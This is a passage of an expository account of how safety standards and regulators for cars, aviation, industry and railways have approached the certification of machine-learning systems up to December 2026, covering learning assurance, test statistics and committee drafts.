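A second RAND study, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), examined whether regulators should wait for better cars. Kalra and Groves compared allowing automated cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. They varied assumptions such as how fast people would adopt the cars and how fast the technology would improve. In every scenario, the early start saved more lives in the long run, in some cases more than half a million. Slightly safer cars prevent some deaths straight away, and experience on the road helps make later versions much safer.

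Knowing when a car has become 10 per cent safer is difficult. Halving the improvement to be proved roughly quadruples the miles of driving needed, so proof by Kalra and Paddock's method would take about 50 billion miles. A regulator who followed the advice would have to rely on other evidence. An average improvement can also hide a shift in who gets hurt. A car might protect its passengers better than a human driver would but be worse at noticing someone with a bicycle at night. And one shocking crash might turn the public against the technology, delaying the benefits that early deployment was meant to bring.

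The argument also does not justify careless testing of prototypes, because it applies only to cars that are already safer than people. In 2018 the NTSB told the Department of Transportation that road testing of new technology "cannot serve to demonstrate safety" and that developers should define safety before they begin. Both RAND's arithmetic and the crash at Tempe support the NTSB's position.

### Harm without a malfunction

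ISO 21448 deals with the kind of accident that happened at Williston. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which means avoiding harm from a system that is working as designed. Such harm can come from the limits of sensors and algorithms, including learned algorithms, or from misuse that the developer could have foreseen. ISO published a first version in 2019, mainly for driver assistance, and a full standard in 2022 that covers all levels of automation.

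Developers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For known hazards, they look for the conditions that trigger them. A trailer across the lane, for example, can trigger a hazard in braking built to prevent rear-end collisions. The developers can then improve the system, narrow its operational design domain or do more to keep the driver attentive, and test whether the change worked. They also use simulation and road tests to search for unknown hazards, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

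Under ISO 26262, the main question about Williston would be whether the braking had malfunctioned, and it had not. ISO 21448 would require the developer to ask whether braking that worked correctly was good enough for a road with junctions, and what would happen when drivers stopped paying attention. The standard helps much less with building the neural network. Salay and Czarnecki observed that the draft addressed hazards, the overall safety concept and vehicle tests, but set no requirements for developing the software. It therefore did not replace the techniques in ISO 26262 that had no meaning for a neural network. The search for unknown hazards also faces the problem RAND identified, because the rarest ones may not appear in any practical number of test miles.

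### A safety case for the whole car

UL 4600, published in April 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. The safety organisation UL developed it with Edge Case Research, a company that specialises in the safety of autonomous systems. The standard requires the developer to write a safety case for the whole vehicle, but doesn't prescribe coding techniques or a number of test miles. It includes long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the safety case must either address or justify leaving out. An independent assessor then checks whether the argument is thorough.

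A written argument makes weak assumptions easier to spot. If Uber had claimed that an operator would take over in an emergency, an assessor could have asked for proof that operators watched the road, and the company's own recordings would have shown that some did not. However, UL 4600 was written for finished vehicles and was not expected to give comprehensive guidance on testing prototypes like Uber's.

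Its preface, which Braband and Schäbe quote from the draft, warns that conformance "is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle". The assessor judges how complete and well supported the argument is, but the standard sets no maximum error rate for a pedestrian detector. The standard was also voluntary, and no federal authority had to accept an American company's safety case before its car went on the road.

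## Aviation regulators write a method for trained networks, 2018 to 2026

Unlike carmakers, aircraft manufacturers could not put a neural network into service without an authority assessing it. The standards they had to meet were still designed for software in which people had written every rule. From 2018, regulators and manufacturers worked on a method, which EASA calls learning assurance, for judging frozen networks. By December 2026, EASA had published detailed guidance and an international committee had a late draft of a standard. But EASA's proposed rules were not yet final, and the draft standard left out the functions where a failure would do the most harm.

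### What the old standards lacked

Airbus, Boeing, Embraer, Honeywell and several other companies joined the FAA and NASA in a study of how aviation might certify machine learning. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) report in *AFE 87* that the group found a large literature on machine learning but little on assuring its safety. The group outlined a development process and looked at run-time assurance, in which a certified monitor can overrule the network. It thought a simple monitor could keep an aircraft safe if it detected and stopped bad outputs quickly enough, which the first monitor on NASA's F-15 had failed to do. It also concluded that the first networks in commercial aviation would be frozen, unlike the adaptive ones NASA had flown.

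The standards bodies had started work by then. In 2019, SAE International, an American engineering society, and its European counterpart EUROCAE merged their new AI committees, G-34 and WG-114, into a joint committee that soon had more than 500 members. Its first product was a statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which assessed whether the existing standards could cope with machine learning. A later presentation by the committee, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), reduces the problem to three assumptions that fail for a trained network: that engineers can write down the requirements, that people can understand the design, and that code traces back to the functions it serves. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, list further concerns from the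 statement, such as gaps in the training data and behaviour that nobody intended. Another is that a network's performance is probabilistic, so the conventional systems that receive its outputs have to allow for that uncertainty.

The York researchers who wrote about neural networks in the 1990s would have found little of this surprising. But manufacturers now agreed on the list, EASA and the FAA endorsed it, and the committee had committed to writing a standard that addressed it.

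### A second V

EASA set up an AI task force in October 2018 and published its first AI roadmap in February 2020. To learn from a real product, it worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing flight software based on neural networks. Their first joint report (2020) used a system that guides a pilot to a runway. The second, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), came from a project that ended in May 2021 and used a system that detects other aircraft. The FAA ran its own project with Daedalean from September 2020. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes how Daedalean applied the new method to the landing system.

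The traditional V runs from requirements down to code and back up through the tests. The new process has two Vs side by side, which make a W. In the first V, developers collect data, train a network and test it. In the second, they convert the trained network into a form that can run on the aircraft's computer, and test it again. The W starts with ordinary system requirements and ends with ordinary system tests. EASA thought this cycle would be a "key enabler" for certifying machine learning.

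In the landing system, a camera on the aircraft takes six pictures per second. One neural network finds runways in them, and a tracking program follows the chosen runway from picture to picture. A second network receives a 128-by-128-pixel crop of the picture and outputs six numbers that describe the runway's outline, such as the angle between its sides. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position. One camera cannot distinguish a small runway nearby from a large one far away, so the software looks up the runway's width in a database. A filter combines successive results into a steadier estimate.

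**Requirements and data.** The developers first define the conditions in which the system must work. For the landing system, these include a distance of 0.3 to 2 nautical miles from a paved runway, visibility of at least 4 kilometres and a sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon. They collect pictures that cover these conditions and label each one. Balduzzi and colleagues adapt the rules for aeronautical databases, such as those that hold runway coordinates. Labels must be accurate, and every item must be traceable to its source. The data must also be complete, meaning that there are enough pictures and that they are distributed like those the system will receive in service. A list of conditions such as weather and time of day may miss something that is hard to put into words, so developers can also use statistical methods to look for patterns and gaps in a large set of unlabelled pictures.

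The pictures go into three separate sets. Developers use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to compare candidate networks. They do not see the test set until they have chosen a network. Ideally, a different team builds the test set from the written requirements alone. If the two teams collect noticeably different pictures, the requirements were probably ambiguous.

**Managing the training.** Before training starts, the developers choose the performance measures and targets, so that they cannot lower a target once they know the results. They also choose which types of network to try. A bigger network can represent a more complicated task, but it needs more data because it can more easily memorise its training pictures instead of learning what runways have in common.

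**Training.** The developers then train and compare networks, and record each run in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. They must show that no test picture got into the other two sets and that the targets stayed the same throughout.

**Verifying the trained network.** The developers wait until this stage to run the chosen network on the test set. They check the average error and look for failures with a common cause, such as one type of runway marking. Daedalean blurred parts of each picture to find out which areas affected the output. This can show that a network relies on the wrong thing, such as a road that happens to run beside many of the training runways.

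**Implementation.** Developers usually train a network on powerful graphics processors and run it in the aircraft on different hardware. To make the network fit that hardware, they may round its weights to fewer digits or remove some of its connections. The program that runs the network is ordinary software, so DO-178C applies to it. But the program could pass every DO-178C check even if these changes made the network perform slightly worse.

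**Verifying the implemented network.** Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that the network keep the performance established in development once it is installed on the aircraft. The developers therefore measure performance again on the aircraft's hardware, along with running time and memory use. They also check how the network's errors affect the filter and the other software that uses its output.

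Finally, an independent reviewer checks that the developers used the data properly and that the data matched the requirements. Developers may collect more pictures at any stage, but they have to record this and assess whether it undermines the earlier results.

The W-shaped process restores some of the traceability that certifiers lost with neural networks. They still cannot trace a weight to a requirement, but they can trace a delivered network to a particular training run, the run to its data, and the data to the requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's definition of learning assurance, which requires developers to show through planned and systematic work that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting network must also perform well enough on new inputs. The first condition resembles the old reliance on a good process, but the second requires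 measuring the network's performance.

### Two flights in Florida

On 31 March 2021, Daedalean demonstrated a prototype to FAA staff on two flights in a Cessna, which made eighteen approaches to runways in Florida. The prototype's networks had been trained on pictures of only some of these runways.

On the first flight, the system gave accurate guidance on the familiar runway, though it briefly lost track when the pilot made sharp turns. The onboard computer could search for runways only once every 1.4 seconds. On an unfamiliar runway, the system worked on two of the four approaches. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system never settled on the right one. Its estimated uncertainty was very high, so it gave no guidance, which is a safe way to fail if the pilot can see the runway. During the cruise between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges,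 which looked like a runway with its two ends.

The second flight began shortly before sunset. The system performed well in severe glare at another unfamiliar runway. As the light faded, it detected the runway later and later. FAA pilots pointed out that in the evening it failed to detect a runway they could see. It did not engage at all for the last landing, when the light was well below its stated limits. On one approach, it underestimated its distance and altitude because the runway's width was slightly wrong in the database, an error unrelated to the neural networks.

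Balduzzi and colleagues, who wrote the report for Daedalean, concluded that the system had performed well and that they understood the failures. This is reasonable for a prototype, particularly as the part meant to reject unfamiliar pictures was not ready and had been switched off. But the flights provide very little evidence of how often the system would fail. Even eighteen perfect approaches would have shown only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate was below about 15 per cent.

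### How many pictures are enough

A network that does well on its training pictures may do worse on new ones. Generalisation is the ability to perform on new inputs about as well as on those already measured. Learning theory expresses it as a guarantee of this form:

> With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new inputs is less than the measured error plus ε.

Here ε is the margin the developer will tolerate, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails because the sample happened to be unrepresentative.

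If the measurement uses the training pictures, the margin has to allow for the network having adapted to them. For networks with millions of weights, the classical formulas usually give a margin too wide to be useful. A separate test set makes the calculation much simpler. Suppose that a frozen network has an unknown error rate p, and that it gets a share p̂ of n independent test pictures wrong. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

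P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives the number of pictures needed:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a δ of 0.001, or 99.9 per cent confidence, the numbers are:

| Margin ε | Independent test pictures needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.8 million |
| 0.0001 | 380 million |

The number of pictures needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many pictures. Even the last row is undemanding by aviation standards, because at six pictures per second, an error rate of 0.0001 produces about two errors per hour.

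The formula is pessimistic because it has to hold for any error rate. A developer whose network made no mistakes on the test would need only about 69,000 pictures to show, with the same confidence, that its error rate was below 0.0001. This is the same reasoning as for failure-free test hours, and it has the same weakness, because a single mistake invalidates the result and networks that interpret camera images do make mistakes.

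The test set also has to stay hidden, because the formula assumes that the developers chose the network before they saw the test results. If they use the same pictures to pick the best of 1,000 networks, they have to divide δ among all of them, and the first row rises from 38,000 to about 73,000. That is still practical, but developers who study the test failures, adjust the network and try again have no fixed list of candidates to count, so the guarantee no longer applies.

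### Independence and representative data

This calculation makes two assumptions that are much harder to satisfy than the number of pictures. The first is that the pictures are independent of each other. At six pictures per second, a camera takes 38,000 pictures in under two hours. A light aircraft flying at 70 knots covers the landing system's working distance in about 90 seconds, so these pictures would come from about 70 approaches. Each approach gives about 540 pictures of one runway in one kind of light, and if the network misreads the first, it will probably misread many of the others. In the worst case, each approach counts as a single sample, and the developer needs 38,000 approaches. Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long the network's errors persisted from one picture to the next, which lets a developer estimate how many independent samples a recording contains.

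The test pictures must also be representative, because the guarantee covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test set. A developer who photographs runways only in Switzerland and Florida cannot calculate from those pictures how the network would perform in the haze over Delhi. The distribution can also change after approval, for example when an airport repaints its markings.

Even a representative sample gives only an average error rate. Suppose 2 per cent of approaches are flown towards a low sun, and the network fails on half of those and no others. Its overall error rate is 1 per cent, which may look acceptable, but a pilot landing towards a low sun has a 50 per cent chance of bad guidance. The W therefore requires developers to look for systematic failures as well as measure the average.

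### What the rest of the system can do

A wrong estimate from one picture does not have to cause a bad landing. The limits on distance, visibility and sunlight reduce the variety of pictures that the developers must sample, and the filter helps if errors are brief. If one estimate in 100 were wrong and errors were independent, five in a row would be wrong about once in ten billion sequences. With sun in the lens, though, all five may be wrong for the same reason, and averaging them would produce another bad estimate.

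To guard against errors that persist, the design also includes an out-of-distribution detector, which checks whether a picture resembles those the network trained on. If it does not, the system can withhold its guidance. Suppose the network would mislead the pilot on one approach in 1,000 and the detector misses one in 100 of these cases. Undetected bad guidance then occurs on one approach in 100,000. The developer can measure each rate with far fewer approaches than it would take to observe the combined rate directly. But the detector's miss rate has to be measured on approaches where the network fails, because a detector that reliably rejects pictures of rivers may still miss an ordinary-looking runway that the network misreads.

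The choice of output also matters, because a pilot can check it at a glance when there is time to look. Daedalean trained the network to output the runway's outline rather than the aircraft's position, and the display draws that outline over the camera picture. If the lines match the real runway and the database is correct, the position calculated from the outline must be right, whatever happened inside the network.

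Neither regulator lets a developer use such arguments to lower the standard for the network itself. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA requires the full rigour of the assigned integrity level and does not reduce it just because the network is one part of a larger system. The FAA took the same position in its first project. Good system design can make a function safer and its failure rate easier to demonstrate, but the developer still has to do all the learning assurance.

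### EASA's three levels of AI

EASA published its expectations in a series of concept papers. These are guidance for developers who want to know early what the agency is likely to ask for, and they have no legal force. The papers sort applications by how much people leave to the AI:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example | Concept paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | assists a person | shows landing guidance to a pilot | Issue 01, December 2021 |
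| 2 | works in a team with a person | steers along the runway, but a pilot can override it | Issue 02, March 2024 |
| 3 | advanced automation, with the person at a distance or absent | lands an aircraft with no pilot | proposed Issue 03, June 2026 |

This scale is separate from the integrity level, which depends on the harm a failure would cause. An AI that only advises a pilot is at Level 1, but its integrity level may still be high if bad advice could lead to a crash before the pilot notices.

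The first paper, EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, turned the W-shaped process into a list of objectives. One of the hardest is to quantify limits on how much worse a network might do on new data, as in the calculation above. EASA supported the MLEAP research project partly to find out how developers could meet this objective in practice.

The second, EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, added material on teamwork between people and AI and grew to 283 pages. Its examples range from a Boeing system for automatic taxiing to software that looks for damage in X-ray images of aircraft parts. Both papers scale the objectives to the risk, so a developer has less to do for a minor function.

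The papers also require explanations for two groups of people. Engineers and investigators need to work out why a network produced a particular output, so EASA wants systems to record data that will help them. Pilots and air traffic controllers need simpler explanations in time to act on them. If nobody can fully explain a network, EASA expects the developer to add other safeguards. EASA asks for both accuracy and explanations, whereas people at the FDA's 1996 workshop had argued over whether accuracy alone was enough.

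At first, EASA would accept only networks that learned from labelled examples before entering service, and it did not allow them in any item at DAL A or B. Level A covers functions whose failure could destroy the aircraft, and level B covers those whose failure could seriously injure or kill a few people.

EASA (2026) extended the technical scope in its proposed Issue 03 and invited comments until 12 August. As well as Level 3, it covers symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Reinforcement learning is a poor fit for the W as Daedalean first applied it. A picture of a runway has a correct label, so a tester can count mistakes. But a program that learns to fly a route makes a long series of choices, each affecting what happens next, and there may be no single correct answer to compare them with.

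### The American route

EASA wrote general guidance first and expected applications to follow. The FAA preferred to start with particular applications and generalise later. It held meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the roadmap keeps existing methods wherever they still work and recommends starting with low-risk functions, with experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as suitable places to gain experience. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with the people who design the system.

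The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is frozen, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service. The FAA plans to approve only learned AI at first. All the evidence from the W-shaped process applies to one set of weights, and the FAA has put off deciding how to assess weights that keep changing.

For a new kind of technology, the FAA and the applicant can agree on how to show compliance and record the method in an issue paper. Collins Aerospace did this for a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose this function because it was undemanding. It is at DAL D, where a failure has only minor effects, and the pilot decides whether to take the advice. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper that explains how this evidence can satisfy the rules.

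Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude from this that existing processes can certify machine learning. It is a precedent, but for an unusually easy case. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs a lot of computing. Collins could presumably use that algorithm to generate correct answers for as many inputs as it liked, so even 380 million test samples would mainly take computer time. A network that interprets photographs of runways is harder to test, because nobody has an algorithm that supplies the correct answer for any photograph.

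The FAA also has doubts about the committee's draft standard, which it thinks concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. In meetings with industry, it has described what it wants to know about a trained model:

- how closely its outputs agree with the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its intended conditions
- how large an error to expect in use
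- how much statistical confidence the developer has in the results
- how much a small change in the input alters the output
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

This is a change of emphasis from ordinary software, for which the FAA relied mainly on evidence about the development process. Testing can realistically show that minor functions meet their required failure rates, but it still cannot demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours.

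Researchers funded by the FAA are looking for another approach to those functions. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) uses three "overarching properties" that could replace a long list of prescribed activities. *Intent* means that the developers have correctly defined what the system should do. *Correctness* means that the system does this in all foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. The developer makes a structured argument for each property and supports every premise with evidence, much as in a safety case.

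Paul and colleagues tried this on a hypothetical system that uses three cameras and neural networks to keep an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown. They assumed DAL A so that the argument would have to be rigorous. They found the results promising but said the approach needed more work to be robust and practical. Such an argument can show exactly which claims about the network matter, but the evidence for those claims is still missing for a DAL A network.

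### The position in December 2026

Three documents were in progress, with different scopes:

| Document | Learning methods | Upper limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983, the committee's standard | supervised and frozen | DAL C | draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07, EASA's proposed rules | supervised and unsupervised | AI Level 2 | comments closed in March 2026 |
| Concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | AI Level 3 | comments closed in August 2026 |

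Supervised learning uses labelled examples, while unsupervised learning looks for patterns in data without labels.

EASA published NPA 2025-07 in November 2025 as the first step from guidance to regulation. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, it gives technical guidance in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA is to address generative AI, such as large language models, later. A second proposal is to fit this general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this work, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, from aircraft design to the licensing of air traffic controllers. EASA had planned the second proposal for 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for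 More AI in the Cockpit* that it had not appeared by September, and that EASA had yet to publish its responses to the comments on the first.

The committee's standard is also late. In 2021, Balduzzi and colleagues expected a process standard from the committee by the end of 2022. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. A report on handling reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. EASA wanted the standard in time to support its new rules.

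The draft would fill a gap between existing standards. Engineers would still analyse hazards for the whole aircraft, and DO-178C would still apply to the code. Between these two levels, the draft adds the "machine learning constituent", a package of one or more trained models together with the software that prepares their inputs and outputs. The W-shaped process applies to this package. If EASA and the FAA both recognise the standard, a manufacturer could follow one method for both authorities, as it can with DO-178C. If they do not, Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that paying for two sets of evidence would make many uses of machine learning uneconomic.

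A manufacturer cannot use the draft if the hazard analysis puts the function above DAL C. The committee presents this limit as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology. The limit also roughly matches the failure rates that testing can demonstrate. For airliners, FAA guidance allows the kind of failure associated with DAL C about once in 100,000 flight hours. A manufacturer could demonstrate that rate with 300,000 failure-free hours, which is expensive but possible. The committee's members have not agreed even on initial guidance for levels A and B.

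It is unclear whether any authority has yet certified a neural network for use on board a civil aircraft. Daedalean dates the first formal documents on its technology, an FAA issue paper and the European equivalent, to April 2022. The company then worked with the American manufacturer Avidyne on PilotEye, which uses a neural network to detect other aircraft and objects. *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* (Warwick, 2024) reported that Daedalean expected certification by the end of that year or early in 2025. Later in 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues still expected EASA's first approvals by the end of the year. The Collins issue paper settles how to show that the altitude adviser complies, but it does not approve the finished product. At EASA's AI conference in September 2026, developers demonstrated cockpit software that helps a crew compare options, and the maker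 stressed that the pilot would still decide.

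## Industrial and railway standards part ways, 2018 to 2026

While aviation committees wrote a new standard for trained networks, the industrial and railway committees had to decide what to do about an entry in their old tables that discouraged AI. The industrial committee's drafts delete the entry and send developers to a separate document on AI. The railway committee is keeping its entry but plans to clarify that it does not cover the tools developers use to write software. By December 2026, neither committee had a finished method for showing that a neural network is safe enough to perform a safety function.

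### Sorting AI by its use and by its class

The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI first met in 2018. Its main safety document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called TR 5469. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). TR 5469 is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements, so a company cannot certify a product to it. Ladkin points out that courts may still treat such a document as a guide to good practice.

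TR 5469 covers three uses of AI: performing a safety function, controlling a machine that a conventional safety function keeps safe, and helping developers design a safety function. It divides these uses into six usage levels. The table applies them to a factory robot arm that must stop when a person comes near.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | a camera network detects a person and stops the arm |
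| A2 | part of the safety system, but cannot make decisions | a network tells maintenance staff that the camera lens is dirty |
| B1 | used only in development, for a function that can make decisions | an AI tool writes code for the stop function |
| B2 | used only in development, for a function that cannot make decisions | an AI tool writes code for a status display |
| C | outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | a network slows the arm when people are about, so a conventional light barrier has to stop it less often |
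| D | outside the safety function and unable to affect it | a network on a separate computer inspects finished parts |

TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes, according to how well engineers know how to assure it:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review it under existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can find additional methods that make up the difference.
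- **Class III:** nobody knows of suitable methods.

One product can contain components of several classes. In the robot's camera system, the code libraries that multiply and add are class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III. A learned formula can still be class I if engineers can analyse and verify it after training, but an image network with millions of weights is too complex for that.

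If the camera network is class II, its developers must put together a suitable set of requirements themselves. They start with the properties they want in data collection, training and operation. They then choose techniques that provide these properties, decide what results are acceptable, and combine everything in an argument much like a safety case. If the network is class III, TR 5469 offers a way to use it only at level D, where its isolation makes the class irrelevant. Level D is also the only level where a component may keep learning in use, so the robot's camera network must be frozen.

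The line between class II and class III depends on whether adequate methods exist, and developers and assessors often disagree about that. It may also depend on the integrity level, so the same network might reasonably be class II in one factory and class III in another. Suppose the stop function acts often and needs SIL 2. Showing that it stays within the highest failure rate allowed at that level takes 3 million failure-free hours, or about four months with 1,000 robots. That is expensive but possible, whereas SIL 3 would take ten times as long.

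TR 5469 is cautious about using a human supervisor as the remedy. It gives the example of a driver who hasn't noticed black ice on the road and takes over from an automated car because it seems to be going too carefully. At Tempe, the operator failed to step in when she should have, but a supervisor can also do harm by stepping in when the machine is right.

### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin argued in 2024 that the document's description of AI does not fit adaptive control. In the wording he quotes, an AI system has a "model", which stores knowledge, and an "algorithm", which queries the model and produces an output such as a prediction. The algorithm is ordinary software that existing standards can handle. Ladkin calls the model an oracle because other software queries it. The description fits the robot's camera well enough, since conventional software queries the network to check whether a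 person is in view and stops the arm if one is.

NASA's F-15 does not fit this pattern because its neural networks were part of the controller. Their output moved the control surfaces, which changed how the aircraft flew and therefore what the sensors measured. The AI was thus in the part that acted on the information, and a wrong command from it could directly cause harm. Ladkin concluded that TR 5469 would not adequately address the safety of adaptive controllers.

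The committee does not seem to have replied in print, but the published text differs from the wording Ladkin quotes, which appears to come from a draft. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the "parameters" store the knowledge, and the "model" is the formula that combines them with the inputs. The F-15's pitch network fits these definitions, with its seven weights as the parameters and the weighted sum as the model. According to a note in the standard, the main diagram leaves out feedback loops in systems that are closely tied to decisions or that change the real world.

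This answers much of the objection about terms but not the one about feedback. When the robot's camera misreads a picture, the mistake does not change what is in front of the lens, but a controller's commands change its next inputs, so small errors can build up, as they did when the F-15 rocked from side to side. Testing is also harder, because data recorded while one controller was flying may not represent the situations another would get into. These problems affect frozen controllers too. TR 5469 excludes controllers that learn in use from every level except D.

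Ladkin suggests asking whether a model is accurate, meaning that its answers match the real world, and whether it is traceable, meaning that it can produce a chain of reasoning that justifies them. An adaptive controller would have to be accurate on every input within its operating limits. This goal is clear, but engineers could not fully show that even networks as small as those in ACAS Xu met it.

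### A third edition of IEC 61508

The IEC's functional safety committee took up the three classes when it revised IEC 61508 for the first time since 2010. National committees voted on a draft between February and May 2025. The scope of the 2025 draft of Part 1 covers class I software, and class II software in combination with another document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft mentions class III only in a note about hardware. Developers can use integrity levels for a chip that runs class III software, but the draft gives them no route for the software itself.

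Part 3, which covers software, was less clear. It listed all three classes as within scope and attached no condition to class III (IEC, 2025). The notes that BSI, the British standards body, published with the draft refer readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 only "for further details". Someone who read Part 3 alone might conclude that a class III network could follow the ordinary software rules. But Part 3 is meant to be used with Part 1, which contradicts this, so the IEC probably did not intend that reading.

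The old "not recommended" entry for AI seems to be gone. In the 2010 edition, section C.3.9 of Part 7 described AI for fault correction. In the draft of Part 7, IEC (2025) marked C.3.9 "Not Used", the label the committee gave to deleted techniques in Part 3. The new scope matters more than the deletion because, for the first time, it explicitly allows developers to use some software that the old methods cannot fully assess, provided they also follow TS 22440.

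This could have a large practical effect because of how IEC 61508 treats failure rates. The committee accepts that nobody can generally calculate the probability of a software fault, but the IEC's draft allows a developer who has met all the requirements to claim the target failure rate for a safety function. A company with a class II network could then presumably claim SIL 2 without 3 million hours of testing. The committee justifies such claims for ordinary software by industry's practical experience. Industry has far less experience with neural networks, so the value of the claim would depend heavily on how demanding TS 22440 turns out to be.

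The AI committee and the functional safety committee both list TS 22440 among their projects, but it is not finished. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* project record.

IEC 61508 is further along. The final vote on its third edition closed on 13 November 2026, when the IEC's project record still listed it as in development. The *Standards Development* page of the 61508 Association, an industry group whose members work on the revision, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The version of Part 4 put to the final vote defines all three classes. It is unclear from the published summaries whether the final Part 1 still leaves out class III software. If the third edition is published before TS 22440, it will cover a developer's class II network only in combination with an unfinished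 document.

### The railway table stays as it is

Europe's railway software standard, EN 50716, replaced EN 50128 in 2023. Its Table A.3 grades techniques for software architecture and has an entry for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". That entry is broader than the old industrial one on fault correction.

At basic integrity, the level below SIL 1, the entry is a dash, meaning no recommendation for or against. From SIL 1 to SIL 4 the grade is apparently "not recommended". In explaining its planned amendment, the committee explicitly states only the dash, but it treats the present provisions as restrictive.

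The committee circulated the draft amendment, *Railway applications*, in April 2026 and took comments until 26 June. Publication is planned for April 2027. The amendment adds guidance but no new technical requirements. The committee said it left the grades unchanged because there are no mature, widely accepted standards for verifying AI in safety-critical uses such as railways, so it would be difficult to adopt less restrictive rules.

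The draft names four challenges that it calls hard. By this the committee means that nobody can yet be confident of solving them, either with existing techniques or with those now under development. The camera that watches for trains at a level crossing illustrates all of them:

1. **Training data.** The pictures must be accurate, and complete enough that the camera is unlikely to meet a situation they do not represent.
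2. **Verification.** Engineers cannot analyse the trained network's structure, so they cannot tell how much their tests have covered or fill the gap with static analysis.
3. **Validation.** The network is useful because it can handle cases that nobody defined in advance, but this leaves developers with no full definition to check it against.
4. **Adversarial attacks and missing causality.** Someone might alter a picture too slightly for a person to notice and still change the network's answer. A network can also learn to rely on something that merely accompanies a train, such as its shadow on the ballast, and then fail on a cloudy day.

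Aviation's W-shaped process gives partial answers to most of these. But the aviation committee also did not extend its process to the most critical functions, and much of railway signalling has to meet SIL 4. The railway committee's caution is easy to defend at that level, but harder at SIL 1, where a developer could realistically demonstrate the required failure rate. If the grade is indeed the same from SIL 1 to SIL 4, it does not reflect the large difference in what developers can show by testing.

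According to the draft, a developer who departs from the grade would have to ensure that the program that runs the network, the training algorithm and the underlying platform all meet the ordinary software requirements. The developer would also need further techniques to show that the training process and the resulting network are sound, but the amendment does not supply them.

### AI that writes the software

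The railway committee is much more open to AI as a development tool. Under the amendment, Table A.3 covers the architecture of functions that run on the railway, and does not directly apply to support tools or to producing source code and application data. The draft discusses large language models that write code from plain-language descriptions, create test cases from requirements, or draft documentation.

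The case for this is that the old methods work on the output of such a tool, but not on the tool itself. If a language model makes a mistake in the rule for lowering the level crossing's barrier, code review and testing can catch it just as they would catch a programmer's. The assessor does not need to know why the model wrote the rule, any more than they would need to know why a programmer did.

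Railway standards sort tools by the harm they can do. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that directly enters the running program. A T2 tool, such as a test program, can fail to reveal an error, while a T3 tool, such as a compiler, can introduce one. The amendment recognises that tools in any of these classes may include AI. The safeguard for code written by a language model is the checking done afterwards, which is weaker if the same model also writes the tests. If the model gets a requirement wrong, the code and the tests may contain the same mistake, so the tests would not reveal it. Reviewers may also stop reading carefully once the model is usually right. The draft's guidance therefore covers checking the output, keeping roles independent and ensuring staff competence.

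A model on a supplier's cloud service may also change without notice, and a developer who has to correct a fault ten years later might find that the original tool no longer exists. *Railway applications* therefore advises developers to record model and data versions and to find ways to reproduce their results in the long term, such as keeping local copies.

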